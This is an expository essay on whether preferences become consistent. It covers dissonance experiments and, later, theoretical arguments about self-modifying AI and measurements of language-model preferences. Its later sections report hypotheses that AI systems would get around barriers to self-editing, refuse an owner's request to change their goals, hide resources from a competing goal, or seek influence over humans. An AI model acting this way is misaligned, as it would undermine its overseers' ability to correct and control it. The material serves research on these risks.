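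### Moral conflicts

The disease problem is a moral choice as well as a problem about wording. One argument McKenzie and colleagues gave their participants was that a person might reasonably want to guarantee that some people survive, or might want to give everyone a chance. Reading about lives saved may draw attention to the first aim, and reading about deaths to the second. Bermúdez uses the story of Agamemnon to defend framing in a similar way.

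A person who has both aims may see that her two answers conflict and still have no way to decide between them. McKenzie and colleagues compare this with Jean-Paul Sartre's account of a student who felt he ought to leave home to fight the Nazis and also to stay and look after his mother. Pointing out that he can't do both doesn't help him choose. But the person with the disease problem has an extra reason to be uneasy. The student is torn between two different acts, whereas she has let the wording determine which programme she chooses for 600 people. She could accept that either programme is permissible and still think the wording is a poor reason for choosing one.

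Other moral conflicts are between a general belief and a judgement about a particular case. Suppose a woman believes that one should always save as many lives as possible, but also thinks that a surgeon must not kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs. She could give up the general belief, accept the killing, or add an exception for killing an innocent person. The disease problem can't show which she would do, because both of its versions describe the same case.

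People lose almost nothing by correcting their error in the Linda problem, because they have no stake in how likely a fictional woman is to be a bank teller, and they have little to say against the rule once they see why it applies. The woman with the moral conflict has no such rule to settle it. If she accepts the killing, she has to approve of something that seems terrible to her, but if she gives up the general belief, she may lose her reason for other judgements, such as sending an ambulance to the crash with the most victims. She has more reason than the doctors had to leave the conflict alone, or to look for an exception that lets her keep most of both beliefs.

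People don't always repair a conflict when they would lose little by doing so, though. People rating ground beef had nothing to lose by changing their ratings, and the researchers had put the two descriptions next to each other, but most people with conflicting ratings left them unchanged. Many of the people rating the beef thought their answers were reasonable, while the doctors thought they had made an error.

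## Do people remove conflicts that nobody points out?

Researchers showed the people who judged the ground beef that their two ratings conflicted. Outside an experiment, a shopper who judges the same beef differently from one week to the next has to notice the conflict herself. Cognitive dissonance theory implies that people often deal with inconsistencies unprompted, because inconsistency feels bad and they want the feeling to stop.

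### Cognitive dissonance

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. It concerns cognitions, which are a person's beliefs about the world and about herself, including what she likes and what she has done. When two cognitions clash, she feels an unpleasant tension, called dissonance, and looks for a way to relieve it. Festinger treated this tension as a drive, like hunger. Later psychologists suggested why people feel it, for example that conflicting attitudes make it hard to act, or that the conflict threatens a person's view of herself as sensible and decent.

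Suppose a man believes that flying seriously harms the climate but has just booked a flight to Spain. He can cancel the flight, or he can decide that flying isn't so harmful. He can also keep both the belief and the flight, and tell himself that one passenger makes no difference or that the trip was his wife's idea. Or he may blame his unease on too much coffee. Psychologists have mostly measured changes in attitude, so someone who relieves the unease in another way looks the same in their data as someone who never felt any.

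This kind of consistency is different from coherence as the axioms define it. The man with the flight may prefer a week in Spain to the small good he would do by staying at home, and his preferences could satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. The tea drinker's preferences violate transitivity, but she compares two drinks at a time and may never feel tension about it. So people could be very good at reducing dissonance and still have incoherent preferences.

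### Rating, choosing and rating again

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced what is now called the free-choice experiment. It has three steps.

1. A participant rates or ranks a set of items, such as posters.
2. She chooses between two that she rated about equally.
3. She rates or ranks the whole set again.

After choosing between two items, people on average rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and for decades they took it as evidence of dissonance. In their view, when someone chooses between two posters, the flaws of the one she takes and the attractions of the one she gives up both clash with her choice, so she comes to like the first more and the second less. None of the axioms requires this change. If she was indifferent between the posters, she could take either one and stay indifferent.

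Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man's true liking is 6 out of 10 for half of a large set of songs and 8 for the other half, and never changes. Each time he rates a song, his rating is one point too high or one point too low, at random. An experimenter picks two songs that he rated 7. Each is equally likely to be a 6 that he overrated or an 8 that he underrated, so there are four equally likely cases. He chooses the song he likes more, or tosses a coin if he likes them equally.

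| True liking for the two songs | Liking for the chosen song | Liking for the rejected song |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.5 |

When he rates the songs again, his errors cancel out on average, so the chosen songs go up from 7 to 7.5 and the rejected ones go down from 7 to 6.5. This one-point gap appears even though he likes every song as much as before, because his choices gave the experimenter information about his preferences that the first ratings lacked. If he always chose by tossing a coin, there would be no gap.

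Psychologists had also found that ratings of the chosen and rejected options move further apart after a hard choice than after an easy one, as dissonance theory predicts. But Izuma and Murayama's *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013) showed, using simulated participants whose preferences never changed, that careless ratings produce this pattern too. The experimenter learns almost nothing new about someone's taste from an easy choice, such as when he picks a song he rated 9 over one he rated 3.

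The same problem affects an experiment with four-year-olds. The children chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third that they seemed to like just as much. They took the rejected one 37% of the time. The researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less. Chen and Risen replied that 50% was the wrong comparison. If a child has slight preferences and takes sticker A over sticker B, her ranking of those two and the third sticker, C, must be ABC, ACB or CAB. C is above B in two of the three rankings, so a child whose preferences never change should take B only about a third of the time.

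### Removing the artefact

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen asked some participants to choose between two art prints only after ranking all 15 twice. These people couldn't have used the second ranking to justify their choice, because they hadn't made the choice yet and didn't know it was coming. All participants chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The figures show how many places the chosen print rose plus how many the rejected print fell.

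| | Chose between the two rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 people) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 people) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, most of the spread appeared before anyone in the second group had chosen, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But those participants made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they chose, so they may have had little to justify. In the second experiment, participants expected to receive the print they chose, and the difference between the groups was larger, though still just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

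Another approach is to make sure the choice can't reflect the person's taste. Sharot and colleagues (2010) told participants they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but the screen showed only nonsense strings of letters. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. Izuma and Murayama note that the effect was weak, and significant only by a lenient test.

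Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) point out in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be recovered. The practical objection still holds, because participants' rankings did spread before they chose.

Psychologists usually report these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A meta-analysis of older experiments found an average effect of 0.61. Izuma and Murayama combined the four results they thought were free of the artefact and got 0.26. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies and found an average effect of 0.40. So choosing something does seem to make people like it more, but by less than psychologists used to think.

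Choosing may not change people's preferences for gambles. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment on risky choices, with real incentives, that found no effect of choice on preferences. One possible reason is that a gamble with stated prizes and chances has fewer features that a person can come to see differently than a poster does.

### Arguing against one's own view

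Psychologists have also tested dissonance theory by getting people to act against their attitudes. In the most common version, a student writes an essay for a policy she opposes, such as higher tuition fees. If she felt free to refuse, she can't blame the experimenter for the essay, as she could if the experimenter had simply told her to write it. The theory therefore predicts that she will feel more dissonance and move her attitude further towards the position in her essay.

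Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed the answers of 3,822. Most wrote about tuition fees, but a third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. Students rated their attitudes and freedom from 1 to 9, and their conflict from 1 to 5. Researchers have since adapted the experiment for language models.

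| | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Rise in support | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse, argued for the policy | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Told to argue for the policy | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Free to refuse, wrote about other topics | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

Students who felt freer to refuse did not change their attitudes more than those who were simply told to write. Arguing for the policy had a small effect. Both groups who did so ended up about half a point more favourable to it than the group who wrote about something else.

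This half point could come from dissonance, because the students who argued for the policy also felt more conflicted. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, whereas we might expect them to change most if they were trying to relieve the conflict. This doesn't rule out dissonance, since the strongest opponents would feel most conflicted and also be hardest to persuade. Another explanation is that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

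Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones defend the theory by pointing out that the students who were told to write rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in the same condition and still claimed support for the theory.

Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer did become more favourable towards it. Sleegers and colleagues reply that a student with a strong view might both feel less free and be less willing to change, whether or not she feels dissonance. They also warn that the theory becomes impossible to refute if its defenders can explain each failure by saying people relieved the tension in some way nobody measured.

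They accept that one failed experiment doesn't disprove the theory, since it tests only one method. But the earlier evidence from this method is weak. The 1983 experiment they used as their model had only ten people in each group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

### Attitudes that move before the choice

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that people start adjusting their attitudes before they choose, whereas in the classic version of dissonance theory they do so afterwards. They offered people a choice between two jobs and asked them before, during and after the decision how much they valued various features of the jobs. As people approached a decision, they came to place more value on the features of the job they would choose and less on those of the other job. These changes are called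 coherence shifts.

In one experiment, a single feature strongly favoured one of the jobs, and people's views of the other features shifted to match. In another, their views shifted in the same way even though no feature was decisive. The first result is less open to Chen and Risen's objection, because if a decisive feature leads nearly everyone to take the same job, their choices reveal little about how they already differed. The objection has more force against *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, which reports five experiments on choosing between snacks. People's ratings of both pleasure and nutrition moved in favour of the snack they chose, and moved further when the choice was hard, but careless ratings would produce the same pattern.

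Simon and colleagues explain the shifts with a constraint-satisfaction model, a network in which each unit stands for an option or a feature. Units that fit together, such as a job and its short commute, strengthen each other, while competing units, such as the two jobs, weaken each other. Influence runs both ways, so a good feature makes a job more attractive, and an attractive job makes its features look better. The network keeps adjusting until it is stable.

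In a simplified version, suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs, one with a short commute and one with a high salary, and she values each of those features at 5 points. She then learns that the job with the short commute is also in a lively part of town, which is worth 2 points to her, so that job now leads by 2. In each round, the values of the leading job's features rise by a tenth of the lead, and the value of the other job's feature falls by the same amount.

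| | Short commute | Lively area | High salary | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| After one round | 5.20 | 2.20 | 4.80 | 2.60 |
| After two rounds | 5.46 | 2.46 | 4.54 | 3.38 |

She has learned nothing new about commuting or money, but she now cares more about commuting and less about money. In a full model, limits on each unit stop the growth. A small chance lead would grow in the same way, which could explain why people's views shift even when no feature is decisive.

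The shifts can also spread to matters that have little to do with the cause. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) describes an experiment by Holyoak and Simon in which people judged a legal dispute. New information about one point changed how people saw every other point in the case, including some unrelated to it.

This may help explain why Savage's older preference disappeared once he had reasoned his way to the opposite one. In a network of this kind, two opposed preferences would weaken each other until one dominated. But nobody measured Savage's attitudes at the time, and the model doesn't imply that the preference with better reasons would dominate.

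### Consistent with what?

Coherence shifts make a person's attitudes fit the decision she is making. In one of the legal experiments by Simon, Snow and Read, some people changed their minds about the verdict, and their view of the facts changed to fit the new verdict. If people's view of the facts changes this easily, it can't do much to keep their decisions consistent with one another.

The woman with the two job offers may come to care more about commuting because she is about to take the job with the short commute. A month later, she finds a house she loves, which has a garden but is an hour from the office, and decides that she never minded a long journey. Each decision fits the values she has at the time. But if she had kept either set of values throughout, she might have made one of the two choices differently, and moving house or changing jobs again would be expensive.

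A preference change caused by choosing could still end a cycle. Suppose the tea drinker swaps her tea for juice and then comes to like juice more because she chose it. If the change is large enough, she will refuse the seller's coffee, and he can't lead her back to tea. If she had started with juice, she would have swapped it for coffee and might have settled on that. She becomes consistent in both cases, but her favourite drink depends on which offer came first, much as prices depended on social security numbers in Ariely and colleagues' experiment. The average effect of choosing is small, so this would probably work only if her preference for coffee over juice was weak. Free-choice experiments can't show whether choosing ends cycles, because a list of ratings or ranks can't contain one.

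It is also unclear how long these changes last. Izuma and Murayama discuss an experiment in which people rated items, made choices and rated the items again on the first day. Three years later, they rated the items once more and then made choices, which served as the control for the artefact. Compared with this control, the researchers found a significant change in preferences on the first day, but they didn't report a significant one after three years.

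People don't seem to need to notice a conflict for their preferences to change. Psychologists once cited patients with amnesia, whose ratings of the chosen and rejected options moved apart although they couldn't remember choosing. Chen and Risen's objection undermines that evidence, because people's rankings of the options move apart even before they choose. But *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments on choice-induced preference in 189 infants too young to talk, who are unlikely to have reflected on whether their attitudes were consistent. Sharot's participants had no conflict to notice, since they believed they had chosen between two destinations they already liked about equally. They may have inferred their preferences from the choice they thought they had made, as they would infer someone else's.

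Sometimes the change may even depend on the person not noticing the conflict. In experiments on choice blindness, a person chooses the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly hands her the photograph she rejected as if she had chosen it. Many people don't notice the switch. Johansson and colleagues (2013) showed participants the same pairs again and found that they chose the originally rejected faces more often and rated those faces as more attractive when shown individually. A participant who had noticed the switch would presumably have asked for the other photograph and kept her original preference.

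## Would an artificial agent make its own preferences consistent?

People can't delete a preference directly. Savage could study a ticket table, but his older preference still had to disappear on its own. A program that could read and rewrite its own code might be able to remove a preference as soon as it found a conflict. Some theorists expect advanced AI systems to do this and so become far more consistent than people.

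### Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's predictions

In a 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would make their preferences consistent. He argued that such a system would look ahead for situations in which its preferences would waste resources, and would change them before it lost anything. Evolution, by contrast, corrects behaviour only in situations that animals actually meet. Omohundro's example was a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Because he expected AI systems to correct themselves in advance, he thought the economists' theory of rational choice would describe them better than it describes people. In *The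 basic AI drives* (2008), he calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless something counteracts them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar prediction in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the website Arbital. He imagines an agent whose preferences among three cities form a cycle like the tea drinker's. It pays $50 for each taxi ride, from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, and ends up where it started with $150 less. The agent doesn't need a theory of rationality to want to change, as long as it counts the $150 as a loss. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation, but he claims that people won't be able to predict any large, specific incoherence in a highly optimized agent.

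The argument that such a system would repair itself has five premises.

1. The system has preferences.
2. Conflicts between its preferences cost it something it values.
3. It notices the conflicts.
4. It is able and inclined to change itself.
5. The cheapest repair brings it closer to maximizing expected utility.

Theorists still use the mathematics behind this argument. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as one answer to why we should expect agents to maximize expected utility. But the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI system will try to become a maximizer, as *AI prediction case study 5* points out in response to Omohundro. At most, it helps to show that an incoherent system can lose something, and the argument's other premises need their own support.

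### Does the system have preferences?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from coherence alone. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be written for any behaviour, including the taxi rides, since an agent might simply like touring three cities. Shah is disputing the inference that because a system must be coherent, it will pursue goals in a way that could endanger people.

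Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to move once the couple settles the argument.

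Her example with a machine is a shopping assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. Perhaps the assistant was programmed to enjoy upgrades. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs these differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change, even if an observer could defend its choices.

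Grace also thinks the changes would usually make an agent pursue its goals more effectively. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a taste for some exact sequence of trades. She doesn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is. People still give the Allais answers, so it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, calls this coherence pressure and allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

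Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah replied that the argument for coherence makes sense if an agent already cares about simple things, such as money. He had meant that intelligence by itself doesn't imply caring about anything. An expert system that answers medical questions might be very capable without preferring any state of the world to another. Grace agreed that the pressure toward coherence probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals, but she thinks it can turn weak goals into stronger ones.

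Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have the internal preferences Grace describes. She suggested that such a preference should tend to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's trick may still work. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a doctor could design a better artificial liver by giving it more health points. Another participant answered that health points would be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that designing an AI system is like designing the liver.

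His objection has less force against a program that stores its preferences explicitly. If the taxi agent contains a table listing which city it prefers in each pair, we can see the cycle in the table, and it makes sense to ask whether the program will correct it. A neural network's choices come instead from a very large number of learned connections, and two researchers might describe the same network as having conflicting preferences or as having none. We can't test whether such a system will repair its preferences until we choose a way to measure them.

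### What a conflict costs and how an agent could find it

Suppose the taxi agent has a cycle, and there is one chance in a thousand that it will ever make the $150 round trip. Preventing the trip is then worth 15 cents, and if inspecting and rewriting the table would cost more than that, the agent does better to leave it alone. Omohundro allows for this in *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008 and published in 2009, where he says that a self-improving system will have an incentive to remove every irrationality "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He also expects adversaries to look for irrationalities they can exploit, which would make a loss more likely. But competition between traders can protect an inconsistent agent, as Laibson and Yariv showed for consumers. Yudkowsky concedes that an advanced agent might keep incoherences that never do it any damage.

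The agent also has to find its conflicts, which is easy in a table of three cities. But an agent that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible plans, and a conflict may appear only when it compares whole plans. *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture, because an ideal agent would have to choose from an exponentially large set of possible histories.

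Even a very capable agent may therefore make inconsistent judgements at different times. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent estimates the probability that a mathematical statement, A, is true. Later, someone asks it for the probability that both A and B are true, where B is a statement that helps to prove A. Thinking about B makes the agent more confident in A, so it gives A and B together a higher probability than it gave A alone. An observer who wrote down both answers would see a violation of the conjunction rule. But the agent never holds both estimates at once, so this isn't quite the error people make about Linda.

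Yudkowsky replies that if a conflict is simple enough for a human to predict, an advanced agent should be able to find it with little computation. This is plausible for the taxi loop, but the prediction is weaker than it first appears because it covers only the conflicts people can predict, and others may remain. It also assumes that the agent will look for conflicts. A person studying the agent's preferences might foresee one while the agent is using its computing power for something else.

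AI Impacts adds that the agent must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent. This again raises Grace's question of why that one comparison should take priority over the others.

### Changing itself

Omohundro thinks self-improvement is almost impossible to prevent. If designers stop a system from editing its own code, he expects it to look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building another program to do the work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also lists self-improvement among the goals that help achieve almost any other goal.

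Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects this expectation. He uses words such as "want" as metaphors, on the grounds that a capable system pursuing an objective will act as if it had fears and beliefs. Omohundro himself gives one reason to doubt the expectation. He warns that if an edit subtly changes a system's goals, the system could behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. Omohundro infers that a system will study itself carefully before editing itself. The system could also conclude that it shouldn't take the risk, especially if the conflict costs it only 15 cents.

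An edit that makes an agent's preferences more consistent might also make the agent worse at correcting later mistakes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) models a self-modifying agent as a learner that includes a component for deciding which edits to accept. It draws on Wang and colleagues' result that edits can improve an agent's performance now but weaken the conditions it needs to learn later.

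An agent may also be unable to edit one preference without changing others. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is spread through much of the mind, rather than being a single piece of brain tissue, concept or plan. Someone's friendship with an old colleague, for example, might consist of memories, habits, jokes and plans, and it would be hard to make it 10% less important without changing anything else. The essay leaves open whether a more tidily designed mind could keep its values separate. The taxi agent's table does, but the values of a neural network trained on human writing may be more spread out, like the friendship.

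### Cheap repairs

An agent that can change itself still has to choose which change to make. The taxi agent could rank the three cities, or it could add a rule against paying to return to a city it left the same day. The rule would prevent the $150 loss, but the agent's preferences would still be cyclic.

The same is true of an example that Yudkowsky builds from the Allais paradox. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, the agent wins $1 million on a number of 90 or higher. If it is set to B, the agent wins $5 million on 91 or higher. At first the agent prefers the 9% chance of the larger prize to the 10% chance of the smaller one, so it pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. Then the first die shows a 9. The agent would now get $1 million for certain with A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with B, and it pays another penny to move the switch back to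 A, which leaves it two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

The agent could avoid the waste by adopting expected utility theory, or by never reversing a switch it has paid to move. The second option is a very simple form of resolute choice. Gustafsson might call it irrational, but it takes only one extra line of code. If the agent's preferences merely have gaps, the policies that Thornley and Petersen describe may let it avoid sure losses without filling those gaps.

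Such patches work for conflicts that the agent has already identified. If it keeps finding new ones, it might eventually need so many special rules that replacing them all with a utility function would be easier. That would support Omohundro's prediction for agents that face many different kinds of decision, but the patch is enough for a program that books taxis in three cities.

### Coherence without noticing

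Besides self-repair, Grace mentions that an artificial agent could become coherent through pressure on the designers and training processes that produce it, or through competition from more coherent agents.

| Process | What changes the preferences | Must the agent notice a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate self-modification | The agent edits itself | Yes |
| Selection | Training rewards less wasteful behaviour, or coherent rivals replace the agent | No |
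| Value systematization | Simpler, broader values absorb narrow ones, through training or the agent's own reasoning | Only if it reasons about the conflict |

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, an algorithm scores the agent's actions and adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. If each dollar spent lowers the score, training will discourage the round trip by taxi. This can happen even if the agent doesn't represent the loop or want to be consistent. But training favors whatever raises the score, which may not preserve the agent's earlier preferences. For example, it could remove the cycle by making the agent indifferent to where it is.

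Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has described several ways in which selection could leave a highly optimized agent looking incoherent. An agent may behave coherently in the situations its training covered but not in new ones, as happened with the bird when it met the bumper. Designers may care enough about saving computing power to tolerate some incoherence that would take too much computation to remove. They may also want the agent to stay incoherent because they don't know of an acceptable way to make it coherent. Dai's example is a proposal to handle moral uncertainty by choosing a moral theory at random for each decision.

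Dai himself points out a possible exception to each case. Training across enough situations might produce an agent that explicitly maximizes expected utility everywhere. Computing power may become so cheap that a company gains an advantage by using more of it. In the system with several moral theories, the part in charge of one decision might use that decision to rewrite the whole system in its own favour.

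Ngo proposes a different process in *Value systematization*, where an agent systematizes its values by coming to treat them as examples of some simpler and broader value. A woman who dislikes litter, oil spills and whaling might come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and then start to care about a rare moss she had never heard of before. Utilitarians go much further and treat most of morality as a matter of increasing welfare. Ngo worries that an AI system trained to form emotional connections with people and to appear trustworthy might systematize both into a goal of gaining influence over humans.

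A preference for simplicity would lead an agent to systematize its values, while conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values, would work against this. Neural networks have some of both, because training tends to favour simple solutions that apply widely but changes a network in small steps, so its existing values may shift only slowly. Ngo thinks that training alone could systematize a network's values, without the network having to notice a conflict. Alternatively, the network could notice a conflict in an unfamiliar situation and reason about how to trade off its goals, and further training could then build its conclusion into the network.

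One commenter doubted that agents would develop a drive to systematize strong enough to override their existing values. Ngo answered that narrow values often don't settle what to do when they clash, and that capable minds will probably find and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Another commenter asked why an agent shouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Ngo's answer to the first commenter gives a reason to expect some systematization, but it again depends on the agent noticing the problem and minding it. Without that assumption, the tea drinker could keep her cyclic preferences for life. Ngo also observes that people rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food, and he suspects that AI systems may systematize their values less than humans do.

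Values can also become narrower. Suppose a system that values resources in general receives further training in which money is the only resource. It would score just as high by valuing money, and if that value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. Ngo calls this value concretization. It could also remove a conflict by discarding one of the values involved.

### A robot that plays chess and checkers

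Omohundro mentions a robot that has to decide between playing chess and playing checkers. Suppose it has ten hours a day and can finish two games an hour. One of its goals is to finish games of chess, and the other is to finish games of checkers. It switches goals every hour and spends the first half of each hour clearing away the other game. It therefore plays for only five hours a day and finishes five games of each.

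Suppose the robot learns to rewrite its own program. It could delete a goal, give each goal its own half of the day, or combine the goals by giving each game a weight. With one weighting, a game of chess counts as 1 and a game of checkers as 0.9. The table doesn't include any time the robot spends rewriting its program.

| Rewrite | Chess games a day | Checkers games a day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both goals as they are | 5 | 5 |
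| Chess in the morning, checkers in the afternoon | 9 | 9 |
| Delete the checkers goal | 20 | 0 |
| Delete the chess goal | 0 | 20 |
| Weight chess at 1 and checkers at 0.9 | 20 | 0 |

Splitting the day would give the robot more chess and more checkers than the present arrangement does, but how it rewrites itself depends on when it learns to do so. If it learns during an hour of chess, it will judge the possible rewrites by the number of chess games and delete the checkers goal. If it learned an hour later, it would delete the chess goal instead. Either rewrite would make the robot coherent.

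If a rewrite has to do better on both counts, the robot will choose the option in the table that splits the day. But tossing a coin to decide which goal to delete would give an average of ten games of each, so the coin toss is better for both goals if the robot goes by averages. A robot that only wanted to stop wasting time would also reject the split, because it would still spend an hour a day clearing boards, but it would have no reason to prefer chess to checkers.

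With these weights, the robot never plays checkers while it can play chess. It behaves just like the robot that deleted its checkers goal, except when chess isn't available. For the robot to divide its time between the games, the weights would have to fall as it played more of the same game, so that a tenth game of chess counted for less than a first game of checkers.

Splitting the day can also be coherent. Grace notes that someone who values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days isn't inconsistent, and the robot could likewise value chess in the morning and checkers in the afternoon. But if in the morning it values chess games played at any hour, it will try to keep playing chess after noon, perhaps by hiding the checkers board. The split then lasts only if the robot's actions under one goal can't affect the other goal's half of the day.

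The robot could also keep both goals as they are. Neither goal may have enough control to finish a rewrite before its hour ends, or the robot may have no way to compare a game of chess with a game of checkers. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when an AI agent's objectives leave it without a preference, it has no known way to form one by deliberating. The agent could toss a coin or apply a fixed weighting, but it still would not have worked out which option it preferred.

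### Protecting present preferences

Suppose the robot has deleted its checkers goal, and its owner asks it to split the day again. Doing so would reduce its score on its remaining goal from 20 games to 9, so it has a reason to refuse. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a similar case, a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. An agent judges a proposed goal by its current goal, and it will usually do less to achieve the current goal if it adopts a different one.

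He allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by giving a high score to futures in which a different function has replaced it. The function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter them from attacking.

This argument works best for an agent that is already coherent. To break its cycle, the taxi agent has to give up at least one of its three preferences, and judged by that preference, the repair is a mistake. If the agent protected each preference as firmly as the chess robot protects its goal, it would keep the cycle and go on paying for taxis. Omohundro avoids this difficulty by assuming that the system becomes rational before it starts guarding its utility function. Until it is rational, whether it accepts a repair depends on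 which preference it uses to judge the repair.

Designers may also be able to build agents that don't protect their goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes goals that give an agent no incentive to stop its designers from updating them. It separately addresses the opposite danger, that an agent might try to get its goal changed. A chess robot could do this if it expected a higher score from a new goal of counting to ten. An agent with neither incentive would leave decisions about changing its goals to its designers, who might remove a conflict it had never noticed or restore one it had repaired.

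## Do language models revise inconsistent preferences?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky made predictions about systems that can rewrite themselves. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally can't do that. But researchers can ask them thousands of questions about which of two things they prefer, and have begun to measure how coherent the answers are.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to these probabilities. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, so researchers have to ask it many times. When they say that a model prefers one option to another, they usually mean only that it picks the first more often.

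### From forced choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the two options, because some models favour one letter whatever it stands for.

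They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and that the chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y)).

The variance measures how much an outcome's utility varies, and Φ is a standard function that converts 0 to 50%, 1 to about 84% and 2 to about 98%. So if the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of means and variances also predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it, the model's answers are close to a single ranking.

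The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, and those models also had fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of them. GPT-4o's ranking changed little when the spelling, labels or phrasing changed, or when the question came after a long software task.

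Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow. They sampled each answer independently, so no model could compare its answers and notice a conflict. If they are right, this coherence arises through training rather than self-correction.

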